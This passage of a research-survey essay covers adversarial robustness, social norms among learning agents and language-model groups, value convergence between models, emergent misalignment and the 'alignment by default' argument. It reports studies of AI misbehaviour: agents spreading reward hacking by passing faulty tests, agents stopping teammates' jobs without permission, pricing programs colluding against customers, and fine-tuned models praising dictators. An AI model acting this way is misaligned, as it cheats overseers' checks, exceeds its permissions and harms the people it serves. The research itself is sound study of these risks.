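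*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that the standard attacks had been too weak. The random noise and the way the network combined its layers made it hard for an attacker's program to work out which way to change the pixels. Zhang and colleagues averaged out the noise, designed their changes against a version that combined its layers more simply, then applied them to the original. They trained their own copies of the network with the published code, so their starting figures differ slightly from Fort and Lakshminarayanan's.

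| Test | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Stronger attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

An earlier version of this critique mistakenly allowed changes up to ten times larger than the rules permitted. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Some of the successful changes still looked like the target class, so changes that look right to people do not prove that a network is robust.

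Larger models have a similar weakness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also fooled large vision-language models, including GPT-4, then a leading model, with images altered at several resolutions.

The first and last rows of the table describe the same network. Ordinary tests measure how often a network is right on average, as does the first of Ilyas and colleagues' two formulas, whereas attacks measure how often it is right after the worst change someone can find. Brain scores and odd-one-out tests are also averages, so a network can score high on them and still disagree greatly with people on images chosen to reveal differences. Even when a search finds no such images, that result is only as reliable as the search, as the standard attacks on this network showed.

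## Do groups of learning agents arrive at human social norms?

Self-taught agents have learned to cooperate with one another and to punish those who don't. But their terms of cooperation can differ from run to run, much as they do between human societies. Groups of language models also form conventions, but the models learned from human text, so these conventions are weak evidence of what agents would arrive at independently.

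### Dividing a cake

In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms asks why people agree so readily that two strangers should split a windfall equally. In his example, two people each write down how much of a cake they want. If the claims add up to more than the whole cake, neither gets anything. Otherwise, each gets what they claimed.

Any two positive claims that add up to exactly one cake are an equilibrium, so self-interest doesn't single out the equal split. If Ann claims two-thirds, for example, Ben does best by claiming one-third, because a larger claim would leave him with nothing.

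Skyrms therefore looks at how behaviour might evolve in a large population. Each member always makes the same demand and meets others at random. The table shows how much cake a player gets.

| Player's demand | Partner demands 1/3 | Partner demands 1/2 | Partner demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (modest) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 (fair) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 (greedy) | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

If *m* is the share of modest players and *g* the share of greedy ones, the average amounts are:

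- modest: 1/3
- fair: ½(1 − *g*)
- greedy: ⅔*m*

Players who get more cake become more common. If a type makes up a share *x* of the population and averages *U*, while the whole population averages *Ū*, its share changes at the rate

*dx*/*dt* = *x*(*U* − *Ū*)

The equation can describe natural selection or people copying whoever does well. It also describes a limiting case of reinforcement learning, in which a learner repeats actions that were rewarded.

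A population of fair players is stable. They average 1/2, while a modest newcomer would average 1/3 and a greedy one would get nothing. But a population that is half modest and half greedy is stable too. Modest players always get 1/3, and greedy players get 2/3 half of the time, so both types average 1/3. A fair newcomer would get 1/2 half of the time and average only 1/4, so fair players can't spread, even though this population wastes a third of its cake.

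The starting mix decides whether the population reaches equal division or the wasteful alternative. More starting mixes lead to equal division, but a substantial number do not. Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, concedes that a result like this shows only how fairness could have evolved. Showing that it had to evolve would require it to do so from every starting mix.

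### Who meets whom

Fairness does win from nearly every starting mix if players tend to meet their own kind. Suppose type *i* makes up a share *x*ᵢ of the population. Skyrms raises its chance of meeting its own type from *x*ᵢ to

*x*ᵢ + *e*(1 − *x*ᵢ)

where *e* is 0 if meetings are random and 1 if players meet only their own type. When *e* is 1/5, the mix of modest and greedy players balances at five modest for every three greedy, and both types still average 1/3. But a fair newcomer now meets another fair player a fifth of the time and a modest one half of the time. It gets 1/2 in both cases, so it averages 0.35, and fair players spread until they take over.

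D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, got very similar results with a finite population. They object that the explanation relies heavily on players meeting others of their own type, which may not be realistic because greedy players have good reason to avoid each other and look for modest players.

The outcome also depends on what players can see. Suppose everyone wears a red or a blue badge, and when the two colours meet, blues demand two-thirds of the cake and reds one-third. The whole cake is shared out, and a red who demanded more would get nothing, so nobody gains by being the only one to change their demand. The opposite rule would work equally well. In computer models with such badges, one group often ends up with more, although the badges mean nothing. Equal division is therefore inevitable only under particular conditions.

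### What punishment can support

Cooperation is harder to sustain when agents gain by cheating. *Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2009) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, shown in the first two rows below. Defecting scores one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

Now suppose that cooperators punish defectors. Each punishment costs the defector 2 points and the punisher 1.

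| Your choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no punishment | 3 | 1 |
| Defect, no punishment | 4 | 2 |
| Cooperate, with punishment | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, with punishment | 2 | 2 |

With punishment, you do best by matching your partner, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual defection. This fits Skyrms's (2017) view that norms are conventions backed by sanctions.

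*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites a 1992 result by Boyd and Richerson that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever the behaviour's other effects. If so, we should expect many societies to use punishment, but not to enforce the same rules with it.

### Fairness across human societies

Experiments with the ultimatum game fit this expectation. In this game, a proposer offers a way to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer as little as possible.

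*"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005) describes a project that took this game and two others to 15 small-scale societies. None of the groups that played the ultimatum game matched the prediction for selfish players, but their behavior varied widely. The average offer ranged from 26% of the money, among the Machiguenga of Peru, to 58%, compared with an average usually near 44% in industrial societies. *Cooperation, Reciprocity and Punishment in Fifteen Small-scale Societies* notes that many people in such experiments pay to punish those who don't cooperate.

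Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for agreement at a more general level. They theorised that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and predicted that people everywhere would approve of behaviours such as helping relatives, supporting their group, returning favours, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. They tested this against ethnographic accounts of 60 societies. Curry told Quartz, in *The Seven Moral Rules That Supposedly Unite Humanity*, that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code".

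The 60 societies are not independent trials, though, because many descend from common ancestors, and neighbours trade, intermarry and borrow one another's customs. All people also share an evolved psychology, which may act as a common inductive bias. The agreement therefore can't show by itself that any group of intelligent agents would approve of the same things.

The categories are also broad. In this theory, a fair division can reflect each side's bargaining power, so a society that splits things equally and one that gives the stronger party more could both count as valuing fairness. As with corner sequences in Go, the amount of agreement depends on how much detail researchers use to describe the practice.

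### Norms among self-taught agents

Artificial agents avoid the problem of shared human ancestry. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained a group of agents to forage for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect after a delay, so agents had trouble learning which berry had caused the harm. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished those that ate it. The punishment came sooner than the illness, so it was easier to connect with the berry.

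Köster and colleagues then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, and the agents became better off overall. They explain that a pointless rule can help agents learn to enforce and obey rules in general, which makes them better at enforcing the useful one.

The experiment offers a reason societies might have arbitrary taboos as well as useful ones. But the designers chose which berries were taboo, so the agents learned to follow and enforce norms without inventing them.

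Self-taught pricing programs give better evidence of invention. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2020 study in which Calvano and colleagues had reinforcement-learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one undercut the others, they punished it with a temporary price war and then raised prices again. Nobody had told them to cooperate or punish. They settled on different prices across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

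Punishment seems to have made this variety possible. Anagnou and Salge contrast the pricing programs with trading firms that compete to react fastest to price changes. A firm can't punish a rival for being fast, so any agreement to slow down would collapse as soon as one firm broke it. Every market with continuous trading therefore moves toward the highest speed technology allows. Between Chicago and New York, a new cable cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5.

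This contrast leads Anagnou and Salge to propose a test for norms in any group of agents. Researchers first check whether the members behave alike. They then remove the members' ability to reward or punish one another and see whether the behaviour disappears. Finally, they rerun the system to see whether it can settle on a different behaviour. If every run produces the same behaviour, Anagnou and Salge don't count it as a norm.

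### Naming games between language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, looked for conventions in groups of 24 language-model agents. In each interaction, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent was shown its last five interactions but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

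Every group agreed on one letter, usually within 15 rounds. The letter varied between runs, as we would expect of a convention, but groups settled on some letters far more often than others.

Single agents' preferences explain only part of this. When the list included the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, which single agents also strongly preferred. But when the only choices were M and Q, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M 51% of the time, no different from chance. By its third interaction, it picked M 56% of the time.

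This happened because the agents' reactions to failure favored M. An agent that had failed with M and then Q picked M next in 85% of cases, while one that had failed with Q and then M picked Q in only 45%. M therefore became slightly more common, which made it more likely to succeed, and the group settled on it. Testing an agent's first choice could not have revealed this.

The researchers also planted agents that always used a different letter from the rest. The share of planted agents needed to change the whole group's letter ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. One model's groups abandoned the weaker letter without any planted agents.

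Larger groups may vary less in the results they reach. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that above a critical size, groups playing a similar game always reach the same result. According to Anagnou and Salge, this size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words the agents could choose from. The researchers simulated the largest groups with simple programs that copied the models' choice probabilities.

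In some of these cases, the losing word would have been just as stable if a group had started with it. So even perfect agreement between large groups doesn't prove that the task determined the choice. A slight bias in the model can decide the result in a large group, even though it would leave the result in a small group uncertain.

### Why these agents are not independent learners

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about cooperation, revenge, fairness and the games researchers use to study them. Developers then train the models further to behave in ways people approve of. When a group of these models punishes a cheater, they may have learned independently that punishment helps, or they may be reproducing what people do.

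Anagnou and Salge call a practice "emulated" if a model reproduces it without the social pressure that maintained it among people. Their example is a study in which models gave up a correct answer after reading that other participants had all chosen a wrong one. Those participants were only lines of text, so they could not reward or punish the models.

The agents in a group usually aren't independent either, because they are often copies of a single model. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows the effect in groups of nine agents that shared two resources, A and B. To complete all eight jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to A and at least two to B. When every agent's prompt contained the same number, 17 of 24 groups sent all their requests to A, and no group completed more than six jobs. When each agent in a group saw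 a different number, nine groups completed all eight jobs. Agents that saw the same number tended to act alike, although the total number of requests to A was almost the same in both cases.

Even so, similar training doesn't lead all models to the same norms. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents decided how much to give one another, and new agents learned from the more successful half of the previous generation. Over ten generations, giving increased among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but declined among copies of GPT-4o. When agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude punished sparingly and did somewhat better, while Gemini 1.5 Flash punished so much that it lost resources.

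In another experiment they describe, by Horiguchi and colleagues, punishment supported cheating rather than cooperation. The prompts told some agents to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly everyone cheated, and agents who punished cheats were themselves punished for disrupting order.

### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents would pick up a practice that their instructions forbade. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code or reporting the fault, or cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

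The table gives results from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The label made a large difference, which suggests agents took acceptance as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included an audit that had reversed the acceptance. But most agents still copied, so permission can't be the whole explanation. Agents could also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that honest code couldn't pass.

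Vaid then planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This is not yet a norm in Anagnou and Salge's sense, because the agents didn't reward cheats or punish honesty. The cheating also didn't last, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again later in the same conversation, but most of the effect disappeared when a new agent took over with only their notes.

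Teammates could also discourage cheating. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 when one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 when two did. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Whether a bad practice spreads therefore depends on both the model and its teammates' behaviour.

### Agents that work for different people

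Agents can behave well individually and still lack a rule for sharing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams where each person had their own agent against a single agent that served everyone. In one of its four settings, agents working for different researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The best possible plan would score 100%.

| Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could talk | Separate agents that couldn't talk |
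|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Many agents failed by doing nothing rather than by being greedy, especially in larger groups. When teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank teammates' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per trial, while Opus 5 agents never did. Groups usually scored higher when agents interfered this way, so respecting teammates' jobs could conflict with using the budget well.

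Adding a leader improved the results. In a related setting, where agents had to merge code changes before a deadline, Opus 5 teams did about as well without a leader once every agent knew which changes mattered most. Agents that had read about fairness and cooperation still needed someone to settle whose work came first. They might have developed their own rule over many trials, but the study did not test that.

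### Common problems and local terms

Anagnou and Salge give sharecropping as an example of a human practice that is partly forced and partly conventional. Where harvests can fail, a landowner and a labourer both have a reason to share the crop, because this shares the risk. That helps explain why sharecropping is common, but it doesn't determine how large each share is. In a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages even when their soil, rainfall and farm sizes were similar.

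The evidence for convergence is strongest for general patterns, such as cooperating and punishing those who don't. Both people and self-taught pricing programs do this, although the programs neither inherited the behaviour from humans nor learned it from them. The evidence for convergence on equal division is weaker, because that outcome depends on who meets whom and whether players can tell groups apart.

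These models don't determine who should be part of the group. In an earlier survey summarised by Curry and colleagues, people had at least moderate loyalty to their local community in 77 of 83 societies, but to the wider society in only 60 of 84. The divide was sharper with the pricing programs, which learned to cooperate with other sellers at their customers' expense.

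## Do language models share values, and is their agreement independent?

More capable language models agree more with one another about which outcomes are better. But most learned from much the same text, and many learned partly from one another's outputs, so their agreement is weak evidence of what independent learners would come to value. Models trained only on old books and newspapers offer a better test. In the closest comparison so far, one such model took the opposite side from a modern model on ten of twelve disputed moral questions.

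### Measuring what a model prefers

AlphaZero's designers specified its goal, but a language model's preferences aren't written down anywhere, so researchers infer them from its choices. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

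They then fitted a formula named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats an outcome's utility, or how much the model values it, as a number that varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ(*t*) is the chance that a number drawn from the standard bell curve falls below *t*. If two outcomes have the same average, the model picks each half of the time. If the average for *x* is higher by 1 and each variance is ½, it picks *x* 84% of the time.

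You could fit this formula to random answers too, so the researchers checked whether the choices were consistent. A model is inconsistent if it prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random answers would produce such cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting, more accurately for larger models. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

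### More capable models agree more

Mazeika and colleagues measured the utilities of 23 models this way and compared each pair using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are in proportion and 0 if they are unrelated. More capable models had more similar utilities. The researchers call this utility convergence and suspect that overlapping training data causes it.

Part of the rise may only reflect better measurement. Suppose two models have the same values but answer inconsistently, so that each one's measured utilities correlate at 0.6 with its real ones. If their errors are independent, their measured utilities will correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other. If both models answer more consistently and the 0.6 rises to 0.9, the correlation between them rises to 0.81, although their values have not changed. The less capable models did answer less consistently, so some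 of their disagreement was probably noise.

Small models may also choose by position. *Geometry of Values* (2026) reports that two small Llama models usually picked whichever option came first. A model that always does this will pick each option half the time when asked in both orders, so it will look indifferent between every pair.

Some of the measured preferences would appal most people. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people and fitted the curve

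*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

for each country, where *N* is the number of lives. The curves implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same method implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Asked directly, the model might deny preferring one country's people to another's.

These exchange rates are much less certain than the rankings behind them. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is exp(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference between their values of *b*. With Δ*b* at 0.46, the rate is 1.6 to 1 when *a* is 1, but 10 to 1 when *a* is 0.2. A model whose preferences depend little on the number of lives has a small *a*, so a slight preference between countries can produce an extreme exchange rate. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that when models worked in different contexts, their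 rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly the same but their exchange rates changed by large factors, as the formula would lead us to expect.

### Do the questions create the values?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenged the use of surveys to measure models' values. Such surveys rely on three assumptions: that the answers reflect the model and not the design of the test, that a model which agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a given culture. They tested all three and found that changing the format could alter the measured values. They conclude that researchers need to check such results much more systematically.

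Later studies suggest that comparisons between models hold up better than the exact values measured for any one model. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes a test in which researchers translated 18 dilemmas into English and gave them to eight models again. The chance of a model choosing a given option changed by about 20 percentage points on average, and a model's preferred answer changed on two to six dilemmas. Yet Claude Opus was the least one-sided of Anthropic's models in both languages.

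Averages over many dilemmas change less. *Geometry of Values* tested GPT-5 mini on dilemmas that set three ethical principles against each other in pairs.

| Choice | Arabic | Chinese | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60.5% | 62.0% | 56.8% | 64.5% | 58.8% |
| B over C | 67.5% | 71.5% | 69.5% | 73.5% | 68.5% |
| C over A | 28.0% | 29.2% | 30.0% | 27.2% | 29.5% |

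In every language, the model favoured A over B, B over C, and A over C. The totals could still hide many changes, because a switch toward a principle in one dilemma can cancel out a switch away from it in another.

Models from different countries can also share a ranking of values. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on everyday dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. In every forum, all three put exploration and personal growth ahead of benevolence and connection with others.

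Models also seem to understate the differences between human cultures. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models gave similar answers for different countries, near the middle of most scales, while surveys of real people showed much larger differences. Models could therefore agree with one another but with hardly any human society.

A single ranking may be too simple to describe a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) concludes that several rankings per model predict choices better than one.

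### Shared answers and shared mistakes

Two models that give the same correct answer may both know it. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence that their agreement isn't independent, as with the Go programs that misjudged circular groups. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, as we would expect if they shared ancestry or an inductive bias.

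Agreement was also higher between more accurate models, which is harder to interpret. The paper points out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may choose those more often. In that case the questions would cause some of the agreement, even if the models had no common source.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that models also give very similar answers to requests with no right answer. In its best-known example, responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" supposedly fell into just two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined this example in several ways and did not find the two groups. They also object that the original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Any two metaphors about time will have more in common than a metaphor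 and a recipe, even if strangers wrote them. With a stricter comparison, they still found some extra similarity, but much less than the original study suggested. They could also make the answers more varied just by changing the prompt. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

### Three kinds of shared ancestry

Language models have common sources at every stage of their training. The first stage is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) point out that modern models are all closely related because they learned, directly or indirectly, from the web, and ask how much of what researchers know about language models is really about this one collection of text.

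The indirect route is training on other models' outputs. A developer may use one model to write examples for another, and the new model can pick up more than the developer intended. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 to behave badly, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers could still start to behave badly, though reading them would not have revealed the problem. The experiment doesn't show how much of the agreement between different companies' models arises this way.

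Developers also decide how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, and both companies train their models to follow these documents. If several companies want honest, helpful and harmless assistants, their models will agree about honesty because the companies trained them toward similar goals.

Models seem to learn moral concepts in pre-training and adjust them in later training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked inside models from seven families for the five kinds of moral concern in moral foundations theory, such as care and fairness. Models already had a separate internal direction for each after pre-training. Later training strengthened or weakened these directions but did not create them. This makes shared text a more likely source of common moral concepts than later training, though it doesn't show which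 stage determines what a model prefers when those concepts conflict.

The text a model draws on can also differ between languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced the moral reasoning of OLMo 2, a model with public training data, to similar phrases in that data. Its answers in other languages matched different parts of the data from its answers in English, and more of the matches came from later stages of training. So a model that gives the same moral answer in two languages may be drawing on different text for each, although both answers come from one network.

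### Models that learned only from old text

If values come from the training text, a model trained on different text should have different values. Asking a modern model to play someone from the past is a poor test of this, because its training text also covers what happened later. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that even its writing style didn't match the period when they gave it examples of period prose, and tentatively concluded that a model might need pre-training on such prose.

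Several groups have now trained models this way. Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on English text published before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) gave talkie and GPT-5.5 moral questions from old opinion polls, rewritten as unfinished sentences. One was about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support her. Each model completed every sentence 25 times, giving a judgment and a reason. Talkie's judgment was "justifiable" for both the death penalty for murder and smacking a misbehaving child, and "unsuccessful" for marriage between people of different races.

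The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. The researchers deliberately chose disputed topics, so this result does not show how often the models would disagree about morality in general. For a third of the questions, they started from subjects on which public opinion had changed most. They did not ask about less disputed matters, such as whether it is wrong to betray a friend.

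The result also doesn't show that talkie has the values of people in 1930. Its answers matched the majority in early polls on five of the eight Gallup questions, while guessing would match about four. The polls date from 1936 or later, so opinion may have changed since 1930. The people who wrote books and newspapers may also have thought differently from everyone else.

The models differed in more than their training text. GPT-5.5 is far more capable, and its developers trained it extensively to be a good assistant. At first it often refused to take a side, so the researchers forced it to choose. Levine and colleagues used two Claude models to help train talkie's conversational version, and talkie's training text included some later facts, such as who was president in 1936. These modern influences should have made talkie's answers more modern, so they probably don't explain the disagreement.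 It is unclear how much the Claude models affected this test, because Yakura and colleagues describe their version of talkie as instruction-tuned in one place and as having no instruction tuning in another.

A fairer comparison would use the "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues also built. It has talkie's architecture and was trained with the same amount of computing power, but on web pages. If the two models answered the same moral questions differently, their training text would be almost the only possible cause.

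### How bad code leads to bad advice

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's apparent values. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model then began praising dictators and recommending crimes in conversations unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

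One possible explanation is that models have a broad representation of good and bad, so pushing them toward bad code also pushes them toward bad conduct. *Value Entanglement* (2026) offers some support for this. In several models, the internal direction for moral goodness overlapped with the directions for correct grammar and high prices, even before the models learned to follow instructions.

The other explanation is that the model imitates a type of character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, and that later training picks out and refines one of them as the assistant. Someone who secretly puts flaws in a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways, but someone who writes the same code for a security class probably isn't.

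Marks and colleagues also describe a model that learned to use old-fashioned names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38. Both behaviors fit a character from the nineteenth century. A general sense of good and bad can't explain them, because neither is morally bad.

Experiments on models' internal activity also point to characters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o, which they called a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned version they examined. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it improved the misaligned ones. Some models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to similar features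 in other models and found many stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf looked for such a character in a model before any harmful training. The model read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as cautious, and Nadaf recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking this difference during harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. But blocking the difference also stopped the model from learning the harmful task itself. This experiment doesn't show which of the two explanations is right either, because a reckless speaker is both a type of character and an example of bad conduct.

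Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found problems with the simplest version of each explanation. If all misaligned models had moved in one "bad" direction, or had adopted the same villain persona, their internal activity should have changed in similar ways. They compared these changes between versions of the same model trained on different data, using a score where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

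| Training data compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |

Misalignment was also worse on questions that the original model represented internally as more similar to the training examples. Distance from those examples had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with how evil the answers were. Models instructed to act evil showed no such pattern. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that seemingly minor properties of the training data matter a great deal. A few good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

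The idea of characters explains more of the results, especially the bird names and the security course. Training on bad examples makes the models behave like the author of those examples, mostly on questions that resemble the training questions. They don't seem to switch to a single ready-made villain character. Under either explanation, the models draw on human writing, so two models that go wrong in the same way may have learned it from the same stories.

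### What independent evidence would look like

A good experiment would train models that differ only in their text, and would need four things:

1. Collections of text from societies that had little contact with one another.
2. Several models per collection, with the same design but different random seeds, to show how much varies by chance.
3. Further training that uses only text from the same collection, with no modern model as writer or judge.
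4. Moral questions chosen in advance, covering everyday matters such as promises and theft as well as disputed ones.

If models trained on separate collections of text agreed much more than chance would predict, shared text could not be the reason. But the writers would all still be human, with the same evolved psychology. Curry's survey of 60 societies has the same problem. To find out what a learner would value without human influence, researchers would have to remove all human text. They would then have to give the learner some other goal, as the designers of the self-taught pricing programs did.

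Nobody seems to have run the full experiment, but some parts exist. Luo and colleagues come closest to the third requirement. They built TypewriterLM's training answers from words in the historical source text, plus a short list of common function words, though Claude wrote some of the questions. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model with an 1840 cut-off, before Western ideas had spread widely in China. Its designers intended it for research on historical language and knowledge cut-offs, so someone would still have to translate the moral questions into Classical Chinese and train a matching English model.

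## Does this evidence support the hope that machines will learn human values?

Self-taught programs have often rediscovered methods that people use, but their designers chose the goals. Their record therefore gives little reason to expect machines to arrive at human values by themselves. It does not rule out the hope that machines can learn those values from people.

The hopeful argument has three premises:

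1. Capable learners come to use roughly the same abstractions as people. An abstraction is a concept that keeps the information useful for many purposes and drops the rest.
2. Human values are among those abstractions.
3. Developers can get a system that has a concept of human values to act on it.

The best-known version of this hope is John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020). Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, asked what would happen if developers kept training larger networks on more data without any special method for giving them good goals. He gave a 70% chance that networks trained to predict the world would end up with a simple representation of human values. If they did, he gave a 10 to 20% chance that further training would make a system act on it, which made this the step most likely to fail. Multiplying the two gives 7 to 14%, and Wentworth put the overall chance of success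 at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

### Why learners might share abstractions

Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises everything about a thing that matters far away from it. Temperature is the standard example. To predict how a hot gas will warm a room, you don't need to know where each molecule is, because countless collisions scramble those details before they can affect anything at a distance. If *X* is the full state of the gas, *Y* is something far away and *f*(*X*) is the summary, then

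*P*(*Y* | *X*) ≈ *P*(*Y* | *f*(*X*))

Once you know the summary, the remaining details hardly improve your prediction of *Y*. For the abstraction to be natural, this should hold for many different choices of *Y*. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, adds that "far away" can also mean conceptually or causally distant. Describing every atom in a wheel would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but a car designer needs only a few of the wheel's properties.

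A computer that could simulate every molecule in a forest would not need the concept of a tree. Real networks have much less capacity, so they benefit from good summaries. Wentworth points out that networks with different architectures and training data develop simple representations of trees, sometimes in a single unit.

AlphaZero's piece values fit this premise well, since the program learned them without training on human games. The agreement between networks about which images and captions are similar supports it less directly, because people chose what to photograph and describe. *An ontology of representations* argues that AI systems are converging on the human-scale world "as filtered through human instruments and theories". There are clear exceptions, such as the faint image patterns that networks use but people don't notice. The premise is most plausible for concepts that almost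 any learner would need, like number and solid object.

### Natural or only convergent?

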